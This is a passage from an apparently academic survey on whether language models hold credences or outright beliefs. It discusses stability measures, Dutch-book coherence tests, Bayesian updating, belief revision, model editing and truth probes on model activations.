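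Kyburg suggests a practical reason to doubt that credence always comes first. He remarks that life is too short to calculate the appropriate degrees of belief for every proposition, "even if they exist". An agent with limited resources might accept many propositions without forming credences in them. Whether a language model does this is partly an empirical question. If researchers could alter an internal state that makes the model treat a proposition as settled, while its graded confidence stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model has two distinct attitudes.

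### Measuring stability in language models

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) turns Leitgeb's condition into a measurement. The paper tests 12 openly available chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All came out between February 2024 and March 2025, so the results may not carry over to newer and larger systems.

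The test statements come from three domains: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some are true, some are false, and others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", are about invented things, so a model should suspend judgement on them. The researchers used a probe, designed in earlier work, that gives each statement a probability for each of the classes "true", "false" and "neither". They count a statement as a belief if "true" has the highest probability, a disbelief if "false" does, and a case of suspension if "neither" does. Each model had between 606 and 715 beliefs per domain.

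The threshold, *t*, is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classified as beliefs. The researchers therefore identify the beliefs first and derive the threshold from them, which reverses the Lockean order. Because the probe has three classes, "true" can be the most probable class with a probability just over one third. The thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. In at least 20 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the threshold was below one half, which both the Lockean thesis and Leitgeb's theory rule out. Each threshold also depends on a single borderline statement, so small errors in the probe can change it.

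Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so one damaging supposition is enough to make a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues instead count how many suppositions a belief survives. If *X* is the set of statements that the model does not disbelieve, the graded stability of a belief *p* is

*γ*(*p*) = (number of *x* in *X*, other than *p*, for which *cr*(*p* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of *x* in *X* other than *p*).

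A belief that stays above the threshold under 900 of 1,000 suppositions has a stability of 0.9. In the paper's example, a model assigns the same credence to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, so its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

To estimate *cr*(*p* | *x*), they trained another three-class probe on the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *p*." They labelled each sentence "neither" if *x* was false and gave it the label of *p* otherwise. They used the probe's probability of "true" as the conditional credence, so a shift from "true" to "neither" lowers the measured stability.

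This makes the scores difficult to interpret. Most of the suppositions have nothing to do with the belief. Supposing that Norminsk is in Jamoates should not affect a model's confidence that Surat is in India, and the training labels imply the same. With a perfectly accurate probe, almost every true belief of a well-informed model would therefore score as fully stable. Lower scores may partly reflect how easily extra words disturb the model's activations or the probe, rather than how the model's beliefs support one another.

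The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Larger models were not consistently more stable. To test how well a belief's own probability predicts its stability, the researchers fitted a flexible curve to some of each model's beliefs and used it to predict the stability of the rest. The median *R*², the share of the variation in stability that the curve explained, was less than half in each case, at 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words.

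Some of the remainder was systematic. Dies and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that 99 per cent of the correlations between the unexplained parts were positive, with medians of 0.23, 0.30 and 0.31 in the three domains. Different models tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same statements. But the researchers acknowledge that the wording could be the cause, since all the models received the same sentences and the same type of probe.

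Even if the pattern is real, it does not count against credences as the basic form of belief, because a complete set of credences includes conditional ones, and these determine stability. The result suggests that a read-out should not consist only of one number per proposition, just as a list of outright beliefs was not enough to predict how an agent would revise those beliefs.

The researchers also tested whether the measured probabilities were coherent. For each pair of statements, they checked whether a single distribution over the nine combinations of true, false and neither could produce the probabilities measured for *p*, for *x* and for "given *x*, *p*". This requirement comes from a three-valued theory of probability and differs from the ordinary axioms. At most 0.21 per cent of pairs met it exactly in any setting, but small corrections would usually have been enough. The median correction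 was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Even if every pair passed the test, a model's credences might not all fit together, and even a small correction can move a credence across the threshold and change the stability score.

In the last experiment, the researchers tested whether a belief's stability affects the model's behaviour. They paired beliefs with almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they measured the probability of the original answer. *Movement* is the average size of the change in that probability from one round to the next, whether up or down.

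If stability matters, the less stable belief in each pair should move more. On average it did in 30 of the 36 settings, 10 in each domain. But the differences were small, with domain medians of 0.011, 0.026 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 11 settings had a 95 per cent confidence interval above zero. One interval, for the smallest Llama model on cities, was below zero, and the other 24 included zero. The settings are also not independent, since the models judged the same statements and many belong to the same family. This is modest evidence that stability predicts something about behaviour that credence alone does not.

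It is also unclear whether the experiment measures belief revision. The challenges pressure the model without giving it evidence, and a model counts as moving whether it becomes more confident in its answer or begins to doubt it. Dies and colleagues warn against treating stability as a virtue, because a false belief that resists all counterevidence would be very stable.

The results also depend on the probe and the method of measurement, so a score of 0.88 can only be interpreted in relation to both. When the researchers instead had a probe assess "*x* and *p*" and calculated the conditional credence from the result, most scores rose close to 1, and reversing the order of the two statements changed them. The two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81, but the less stable belief now moved more in only 26 of the 36 settings. A second type of probe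 largely reproduced the main findings. A third, simpler type gave several models much lower stability for cities and showed a less consistent link between stability and behaviour.

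## Do models obey the rules of logic and probability?

No agent with limited time and memory fully satisfies the probability axioms or the AGM postulates. So attributing credences or a belief set to a language model can only mean that the model comes close enough for the description to be useful. Researchers have measured how close models come, mostly to the probability axioms.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

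The Dutch book argument links incoherent credences to guaranteed losses. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this link to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of various events on the next trading day. To define the events, they divided the next day's return by the standard deviation of the previous 60 and split the result into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges and their combinations make up 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers, and did this for 100 stock-date pairs from the second half of 2025.

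In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the wide range should have a probability equal to their sum, 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on each narrow range from the model for a total of $0.7833 and sell it a ticket on the wide range for $0.8167, where each ticket pays $1 if the return falls in its range. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, and she keeps about $0.033.

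With 14 events there are many possible combinations of bets, so Andrews and Sarkar use a linear program to find the best one. Let *pᵢ* be the probability the model states for event *i*, and *bᵢ* the bookmaker's stake on it, which is negative if she bets against it. *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. The program calculates

*L*(*p*) = max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)], where Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

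The expression in square brackets is the bookmaker's worst-case profit. The program finds the stakes that maximize this profit, and the limit on the total stake keeps it finite. In the example, she stakes a third on each event and makes about 0.011. *L*(*p*) also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change it makes to any one probability. Here, the correction raises the two lower probabilities by 0.011 and lowers the highest by the same amount.

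If the profit is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that this is all the axioms require of them, so no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. The answers may still be absurd, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would pass.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So making the forecasts coherent would take an average correction of about 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model and 20 for the least coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier penalties between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

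Strictly speaking, even GPT-OSS-120B violates the axioms. Rounding its answers to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, but the profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 pairings. Still, hardly anyone would claim to know a person's credences to within a fifth of a percentage point, and a single set of credences describes the model very well for these 14 events. The model may have counted how many of the 60 returns fell into each range, since answers based on the same count would be consistent with each other. Adding the counts to the prompt made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count the returns itself made them less coherent.

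Coherence got worse when the events had more logical connections. Asking about combinations of two stocks' returns, as well as each stock separately, added another 0.0024 to the profit. The larger number of events to bet on doesn't fully explain this, because among sets with the same number of events, the more closely connected ones were also less coherent.

When they put all 14 events into a single question, the incoherence almost disappeared. GPT-OSS-120B can thus produce coherent forecasts when the related events appear together. But coherence within one answer is weaker evidence for credences than coherence across separate sessions, because the model may just adjust each number to fit the others as it writes them.

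### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the user to the prompt. In three of them, the user mentioned having had coffee, having a phone battery at 70 per cent, or feeling optimistic. In another, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some irrelevant details increased the profit about tenfold.

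A small effect on each answer is enough to do this. Suppose that the note about the gut feeling moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Probabilities of 0.30 for an event and 0.70 for its negation then become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. A bookmaker who divides her stake equally between the two makes a profit of 0.02, ten times the original average. (The figures are invented.)

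The user's gut feeling is about the event in one session and about its negation in the other. If the model treats each feeling as weak evidence, it can reasonably raise both probabilities, because it never has both pieces of evidence at once. This reasoning does not apply to the remarks about coffee or the phone battery, which are irrelevant to the stock. If such remarks change the answer, the answer does not reliably measure a stable credence.

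### Negations and alternatives

A Dutch book measure combines all the axioms in one number, whereas Li, He and Li (2026) test several requirements separately in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For every label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two does. They compared Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, with the openly available language model Qwen3.8-27B, for which they recorded both token probabilities and stated probabilities.

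The probabilities that a label applies and that it does not should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, Qwen's stated probabilities by 0.122 and its token probabilities by 0.293. Two numbers chosen independently at random between 0 and 1 would be off by 0.333 on average. Qwen's token probabilities therefore satisfy this rule only slightly better than random numbers would, even though they largely agree with Jev's about which labels are likely.

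A model can pass one coherence test and fail another. Jev did fairly well on negations, but when asked about the three labels separately, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Qwen's token probabilities added up to only 0.71.

### Updating on evidence

A model's credences can be coherent at one time and still change incorrectly. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examined whether models update their probabilities consistently with their own beliefs. According to Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the method compares a model's new probabilities with those that follow from the priors and likelihoods it gave itself, over four fixed hypotheses. In the earlier example of the animal in the barn, a model that gave the vet's starting figures should end with a credence of 0.63 that the animal is a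 bat. A credence of 0.50 would be inconsistent with those figures, whatever the animal turned out to be.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to update on evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rule of thumb often did better on practical tasks than an exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some respects.

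This is a problem for reading out credences, because the test shows that the model's numbers do not fit together but does not show why. If 0.50 is a better answer than 0.63, the model may have used information that its stated priors and likelihoods leave out, in which case they are not the credences that guide its answer. Alternatively, they may be its credences, but it does not update them by conditionalization.

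Filbry and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by giving the model its prior. In one of their two settings, the model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In the other, called ProteinWorld, it runs experiments to classify fictional proteins whose names and properties the researchers generate anew each time, so it can't rely on memory. They compare the model's probabilities, *q*, with the correct Bayesian ones, *p*, by calculating

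KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*h*) log[*p*(*h*) / *q*(*h*)],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses *h*. The result is zero if the two agree. In the barn example, 0.50 instead of 0.63 gives only 0.035 with natural logarithms, whereas 0.99 gives about 1.04. The measure is severe on models that nearly rule out a hypothesis the evidence leaves open.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, recent models calculated the exact probabilities in simpler problems and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer in problems that have no exact formula. This is strong evidence that current systems can apply Bayes' rule to probabilities someone gives them, but their own credences may still be incoherent.

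The theorem also implies that a Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences she might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. One can test this without asking for likelihoods. If she expects to become more confident on average, she should be more confident already. The vet thinks there is a 0.38 probability that she will learn the animal is active after dark, which would raise her credence in a bat to 0.63. She thinks there is a 0.62 probability that she will learn it is not, which would lower her credence to about 0.10. The weighted average is 0.30, her current credence.

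In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while its earlier answers remain in the text. These answers come from the model's own probabilities and add no information about the world, so the probabilities should not change on average, but they drifted in the early rounds. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a related test on models that choose experiments. The models overreacted to new data, and the first results seemed to replace most of their earlier beliefs.

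Larger and more capable models appear to update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, at least among those with only pre-training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports this pattern in a comparison of models from five families. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures how closely a model's updates correlate with Bayesian ones during a game. In early rounds, the model's internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem more closely than its stated beliefs did, but its updating got worse as the game went on. Correlation is a lenient standard, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect score.

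### Withdrawing a conclusion

In *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (2024), Wilie and colleagues tested belief revision without using numerical credences. Their dataset, Belief-R, builds on a psychological experiment by Ruth Byrne. The model first gets two premises: if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then gets a third premise, that she will study late in the library if the library stays open. Given this premise, most people say she may or may not study late, because the library might close. When the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, most people keep the original conclusion.

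The dataset has 1,074 questions where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. At least four of five human annotators agreed on the underlying examples. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on the two types of question. The researchers tested about 30 models, the most capable of which, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now old. Even models that reliably drew the original conclusion scored only about 50 per cent. A program that never withdrew a conclusion would get the same score, with 100 per cent on one type and 0 on the other. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions were usually worse at keeping them.

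This probably doesn't show a failure to revise beliefs rationally. The questions ask what *necessarily* follows if all the premises are true. In classical logic, the first two premises imply that she will study late, whatever one adds to them. The premise about the library doesn't contradict them, so the AGM postulate of vacuity requires an agent to keep everything it believed. A model that keeps its conclusion therefore obeys AGM theory, but Belief-R counts its answer as wrong.

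The human answer is still sensible, because people take the remark about the library as a hint that the first premise has exceptions, and so they weaken it. Belief-R therefore mainly tests whether a model picks up such hints. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped in 2024. Reasoning made a large difference in the probability problems that Filbry and colleagues set in 2026, but those problems state every probability, so the improvement does not show that newer models are better at recognising an unstated exception.

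None of this tests the AGM postulates individually. To test vacuity, a researcher could tell a model that Tweety is yellow and check whether it keeps all its earlier beliefs. To test extensionality, she could give it the same information in two logically equivalent wordings and compare the results. Testing success would require a source that the model has good reason to trust. To test the two postulates about conjunctions, she could compare a model that learns two facts together with one that learns them in sequence. Each test requires sampling the model's beliefs before and after it gets the new information, which is more than Belief-R collects.

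Some of the probability experiments resemble these tests. When a remark about coffee changes a model's forecast, irrelevant information has affected its beliefs. But a change of a few percentage points may not turn any "yes" into a "no", and then the belief set would stay the same, as AGM theory requires.

### Editing a belief

Developers can also try to change a model's beliefs by adjusting its weights. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on an artificial text about people, places and organisations, because the comparison requires knowing what evidence the training text contains, and nobody knows this exactly for an ordinary chatbot. Some facts in the artificial text make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects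 what their occupation probably is.

The Bayesian comparison model counts how often each statement occurs in the text. To calculate the probability of an occupation, it considers every place where the person might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school).

Suppose that 70 per cent of one university's graduates are politicians and 10 per cent of another's, and that these are the only two possibilities. If the probability that a woman attended the first university rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the probability that she is a politician should rise from 0.13 to 0.67. (These figures are invented, but one of the researchers' examples has the same form.)

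They tried 5,000 such changes. The edited model nearly always repeated the new fact, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question about the same person, the model agreed with the Bayesian only 1 per cent of the time. It gave the new university but still gave the old occupation. It also did not affirm the statement that the new fact "is true", and its probabilities for a sentence and its negation were inconsistent both before and after the edit.

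Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also doubt that this kind of editing should lead to rational revision. It trains the model to produce one particular sentence, and nothing in the model's earlier training taught it to draw the consequences when its weights change in this way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about editing than about how a model responds to evidence it reads. Training a model to update its beliefs seems more promising. Andrews cites 2026 research in which Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model and found that the improvement carried over to new tasks.

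The two standards differ on part of this failure. AGM theory allows an agent to learn that a woman went to a different university and keep believing that she is a film producer, because the two are logically compatible. A Bayesian who knows how many of that university's graduates go into politics has to change her credence that the woman is a film producer. The edited model fails both standards when it accepts a sentence but doesn't accept that the sentence is true. AGM's closure rule also forbids this, at least when the logic includes the usual rule for "true".

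### The two standards on the same answers

Suppose a model gives a proposition *A* a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0.4. These sum to 1.1, which violates the probability axioms. But with a belief threshold of 0.6, the model believes *A* and does not believe its negation. Its belief set, which contains *A* and whatever follows from it, is consistent. The model may therefore seem to have consistent beliefs but incoherent credences, which would make outright belief the better description.

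But the qualitative standard also forbids much less here. With a threshold *λ*, a model believes both a proposition and its negation only if each has a probability of at least *λ*, so the two must add up to at least 2*λ*, or 1.8 with a threshold of 0.9. A sum that is too low never leads to a contradiction. If a program picked both numbers independently at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a contradiction would be (1 − *λ*)², which is 16 per cent with a threshold of 0.6 and 1 per cent with a threshold of 0.9.

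The answers that Li and colleagues collected allow a comparison on real data. They asked about 480 pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and counted an answer as "yes" if its probability was above one half:

| Read-out | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 | 448 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 | 423 |
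| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 | 280 |

If a "yes" counts as belief and any other answer counts only as a lack of belief, Qwen's token probabilities produce the fewest contradictions, 4 out of 480, compared with 31 for Jev. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one for coherence, where Qwen's token probabilities were by far the worst. Qwen does well here because it often rejects both a statement and its negation, which this method treats as suspending judgment. A program that answered "no" to every question would likewise produce no contradictions.

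In ordinary conversation, someone who answers "no" when asked whether it is raining usually means that it isn't raining. If we interpret Qwen's answers this way, each of the 196 pairs contains a contradiction, and the total rises from 4 to 200. So a researcher has to decide whether "no" expresses disbelief or only a lack of belief before she can say whether the model is consistent. She could also let the model answer "I don't know", to give it a separate way to suspend judgement.

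Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove at least 22 of Jev's 31 contradictory pairs, because in those 22 the statement itself had a probability below 0.7. But this improves consistency by recording fewer beliefs, and Jev's probabilities would be just as incoherent.

The qualitative standard is stricter than the probabilistic one in some respects. As in the lottery paradox, coherent credences can produce an inconsistent belief set. Suppose exactly one of three equally probable labels applies, and a model counts as believing any statement to which it gives a credence above 0.6. The model then believes of each label that it does not apply, because each of those statements has a credence of 2/3. AGM theory also requires logical closure, which a model can violate without contradicting itself. For example, if it believes that two of the labels do not apply, it must also believe that the third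 one does. Tests that use only pairs of statements and their negations do not check for closure, which is presumably the hardest requirement for a belief set to meet.

Belief sets therefore do well on these pairs mostly because the test is easy to pass, and they lose their apparent advantage once suspending judgment no longer counts as a success. A fairer comparison would also consider how often a model commits itself. Apart from possible ties at exactly one half, Jev accepts one statement and rejects the other in 448 of the 480 pairs, compared with 423 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 280 for its token probabilities. The three rank in the same order on coherence.

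### Incoherent beliefs or a faulty read-out

Even clear violations of the axioms may not reflect the model's beliefs. The simplest alternative is that its answers vary at random. Li and colleagues checked this by asking Jev every question twice. Random variation alone would have made the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differ from 1 by about 0.013, much less than the 0.064 they found. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95 per cent of its answers were identical. Averaging the answers made them only slightly more coherent.

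It is harder to rule out a read-out that distorts every answer in a similar way. With the same Qwen model and the same questions, the token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.264 less than 1 on average, while the stated probabilities added up to 0.054 more than 1. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the method rather than the model's underlying judgement. We can't tell from this result how large that part is, or whether either method reveals the judgement at all.

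A violation of the axioms shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the read-out is unfaithful. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, suggest a way to tell which. If the read-out gives the same results for different wordings of a question and still violates the axioms, one can attribute the violation to the beliefs. To test the axioms, they used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where Surat is located?" Answering this requires knowing that Surat is in India and then naming India's capital, so a model should be at least as confident about the second step alone as about the whole question. They measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed. In 31 per cent of cases, the model was less confident about the second step than about the whole question.

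They attribute these failures to the model itself, but by their own criterion they can't be sure. Rephrasing a question changed the measured confidence by 0.163 on average, so the read-out was not faithful enough. A share based on 16 answers can also have a standard error of up to 0.125. Some of the violations probably reflect real incoherence, but the 31 per cent also includes measurement errors.

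A model's answers may also be incoherent because they come from different characters. A language model can play many roles, and a cautious doctor and an optimistic investor need not agree. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for all the questions in a test. He and Sarkar did this by telling the model each time that it was a probabilistic forecaster, so the incoherence they found is hard to explain as a disagreement between roles, although a single instruction may not fix the role completely.

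When credences are converted to yes-or-no beliefs, small measurement errors have no effect far from the threshold but can be exaggerated close to it. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the read-out is off by 0.06. A credence of 0.95 still counts as a belief, so the error doesn't show up in the belief set. A credence of 0.65 may be read as 0.59, and the researcher then records that the model suspends judgment.

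An incoherent read-out may accurately reflect what a model believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can actually hold beliefs that do not form a valid probability distribution. If a model's beliefs are like this, adjusting its answers until they satisfy the probability axioms would hide a real feature of those beliefs.

### The comparison with people

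People violate the probability axioms too, and we still say they have credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements deviate from the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. If incoherence does not prevent people from having credences, it can't by itself show that models have none.

The resemblance is only partial. According to support theory, an influential account of human judgement, the probabilities people give to a proposition and its negation add up to about 1, while those they give to three or more alternatives add up to more than 1. Jev roughly fit this pattern, but Qwen's token probabilities for three alternatives added up to less than 1. The theory also predicts that people will find "*B* or *C*" more probable than "not *A*", even when the two are equivalent, but both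 systems gave "not *A*" the higher probability.

Some models may do at least as well as people on simple tests. Li and colleagues mention a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that people, GPT-4o and Claude all updated fairly accurately from their own priors and likelihoods. But in 99 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 96 per cent of Claude's, the likelihood ratio was infinite because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' theorem then requires certainty in the other hypothesis, so the test provides little evidence of how the models handle inconclusive evidence.

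We attribute credences to people because credences help explain how they bet, hedge and look for more information, not because people obey the axioms. The comparison with people removes an objection to attributing credences to models, but we still need evidence that credences help explain what models do. The comparison also supports attributing outright beliefs to models just as much. The author in the preface paradox clearly has beliefs, even though they are inconsistent because she believes each claim in her book and also believes that at least one of them is false.

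## What a model's activations encode

Incoherent answers may come from a faulty read-out, so researchers have also looked for beliefs in the activations. They might find a signal that separates true statements from false ones, which would suit a belief set, or one that varies with the model's confidence, which would suit credences. If they find several signals that only sometimes agree, neither kind of read-out could rely on just one.

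### Early probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". About half were true. They trained a small neural network to predict from the activations of Facebook's OPT-6.7B model whether a statement was true. They trained the network on five subjects at a time and tested it on the sixth, where it did fairly well.

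Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels, using pairs of contradictory statements. They trained it so that the scores for the two statements in a pair would add up to 1 and one of them would be close to 0. The first requirement comes from the probability axioms, and the second favours yes-or-no verdicts. So if such a probe returns coherent scores close to 0 or 1, that may reflect its training rather than the form of the model's beliefs.

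Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods fail to generalize in very basic ways. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, training ten versions for each test and keeping the best. Then they tried it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three late layers of the model:

| Statements tested | Negated statements in training | Accuracy |
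|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | About companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | None | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | None | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | About scientific facts | 57–63% |

Guessing would get about 50 per cent of the negated facts right. A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negation the same way as the original statement, so it would get only about 18 per cent right. The real probe did better than that but worse than guessing. Adding negated statements from the other subject helped only a little, even though the training data then included the original versions of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple statements, rather than truth itself.

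If a probe does not handle negation, a read-out based on it would often put a statement and its negation into the same belief set, or give both a high credence. Neither result would show that the model's own beliefs are inconsistent. Researchers have to check that a probe handles negation before they use it to compare the two forms of belief.

### What a score of 0.8 measures

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

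score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

Here *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and *z* measures how far a statement lies from the boundary between "true" and "false". If *z* is 1.39, the score is 0.80. If another researcher trains the probe with a weaker penalty on large weights, and *w* and *b* come out twice as large, the score for the same statement rises to 0.94, although the model has not changed.

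Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that rescaling a distance to between 0 and 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. One can recalibrate a probe so that 80 per cent of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true, but the score then reflects how many of the test statements are true rather than how confident the model is in them. Suppose a model is certain of 100 statements, 80 of which are true, and the probe cannot tell them apart. A calibrated probe gives each statement 0.8, although the model's credence is 1. If the model instead had a credence of 0.6 in each statement and all of them were true, the calibrated score would be close to 1.

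The true-or-false labels used to train a probe also reflect what people know, which the model may not. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but a model may never have learned anything about Bissau. If so, training on that label teaches the probe to report disbelief where the model has no view.

A belief-set read-out is less sensitive to the size of the weights, because doubling them leaves every statement on the same side of the boundary. But the position of the boundary still depends on the labels, so verdicts on borderline statements remain doubtful. A credence read-out needs the number to be right, so a researcher has to compare the scores with something in the model that varies by degree, not only with a list of truths.

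### One axis or three classes

Most truth probes place truth at one end of a single direction and falsehood at the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that such a probe has nowhere to put a statement about which the model knows nothing. They write *K* for the information a model retains from training and distinguish three cases:

- *p* is *true* for the model if P(*p* | *K*) ≥ *ζ*;
- *p* is *false* for the model if P(¬*p* | *K*) ≥ *ξ*;
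- *p* is *neither* if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

This is a belief threshold with a second threshold for disbelief. If both are 0.8 and the probabilities are coherent, "neither" covers every credence between 0.2 and 0.8. All three classes fit on one axis, with "neither" in the middle. The objection therefore applies to probes that allow only two verdicts, but not to credences, since an agent can have a credence of 0.5. A third direction would be necessary only if a model could have little support for both *p* and its negation at the same time, say 0.1 for each. Such numbers would be something like the amount of evidence the model has, rather than credences.

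To find out what models do, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad assembled more than 22,000 statements, including negated ones, about cities, medicines and words, the same three domains as in the stability measurements. For the third class they needed statements no model could know anything about, so they invented the things the statements describe. A program counted how often short sequences of letters follow one another in real names and used these frequencies to generate new names, including 500 for cities. The researchers removed those that appeared in a geographical database, then searched the web for the rest and removed any within a letter or two of a real city's name. This left 219, which they assigned at random to 138 invented countries. One of the resulting statements is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

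Their probe, sAwMIL, also drops the assumption that the last token carries the whole signal. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until "Latvia" appears. The researchers first treat each sentence as a bag of tokens. To detect truth, they assume that at least one token in a true sentence carries the signal and that no token in any other sentence does. They then take the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true, here "Latvia", and train a second classifier to separate them from all other tokens. They repeat the procedure for falsehood and for "neither", and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

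A method called conformal prediction then turns the probe's scores into a set of labels. It uses a separate group of statements to choose cut-offs so that the set contains the correct label with at least a specified probability, such as 90 per cent. The set may contain only "true", or both "true" and "neither" if the scores don't clearly separate them. This gives the probe's uncertainty a precise meaning, but the guarantee covers agreement with the researchers' labels and doesn't measure the model's confidence.

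Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 openly available models from 2024 with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Older probes often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The three-class probes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to subjects outside its training data. Asking the models directly worked less well because they tended to favour one answer. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct chose "false" too often.

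"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" also tests whether models use what its probe, sAwMIL, detects. The activations were shifted along the probe's direction for "true" just before the deciding word, and the effect on the correct word was compared with the effect on a random one. The difference, measured in units of the unexplained variation in the data, was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the simplest older probe. Another older probe reached 0.411 although it transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can influence a model's output without being a general representation of truth.

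Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions for "true" and "false" by their cosine, which is −1 if two directions are exactly opposite. The two directions were not exactly opposite, and those from sAwMIL were less opposed than those from a simpler three-class probe. The researchers infer that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

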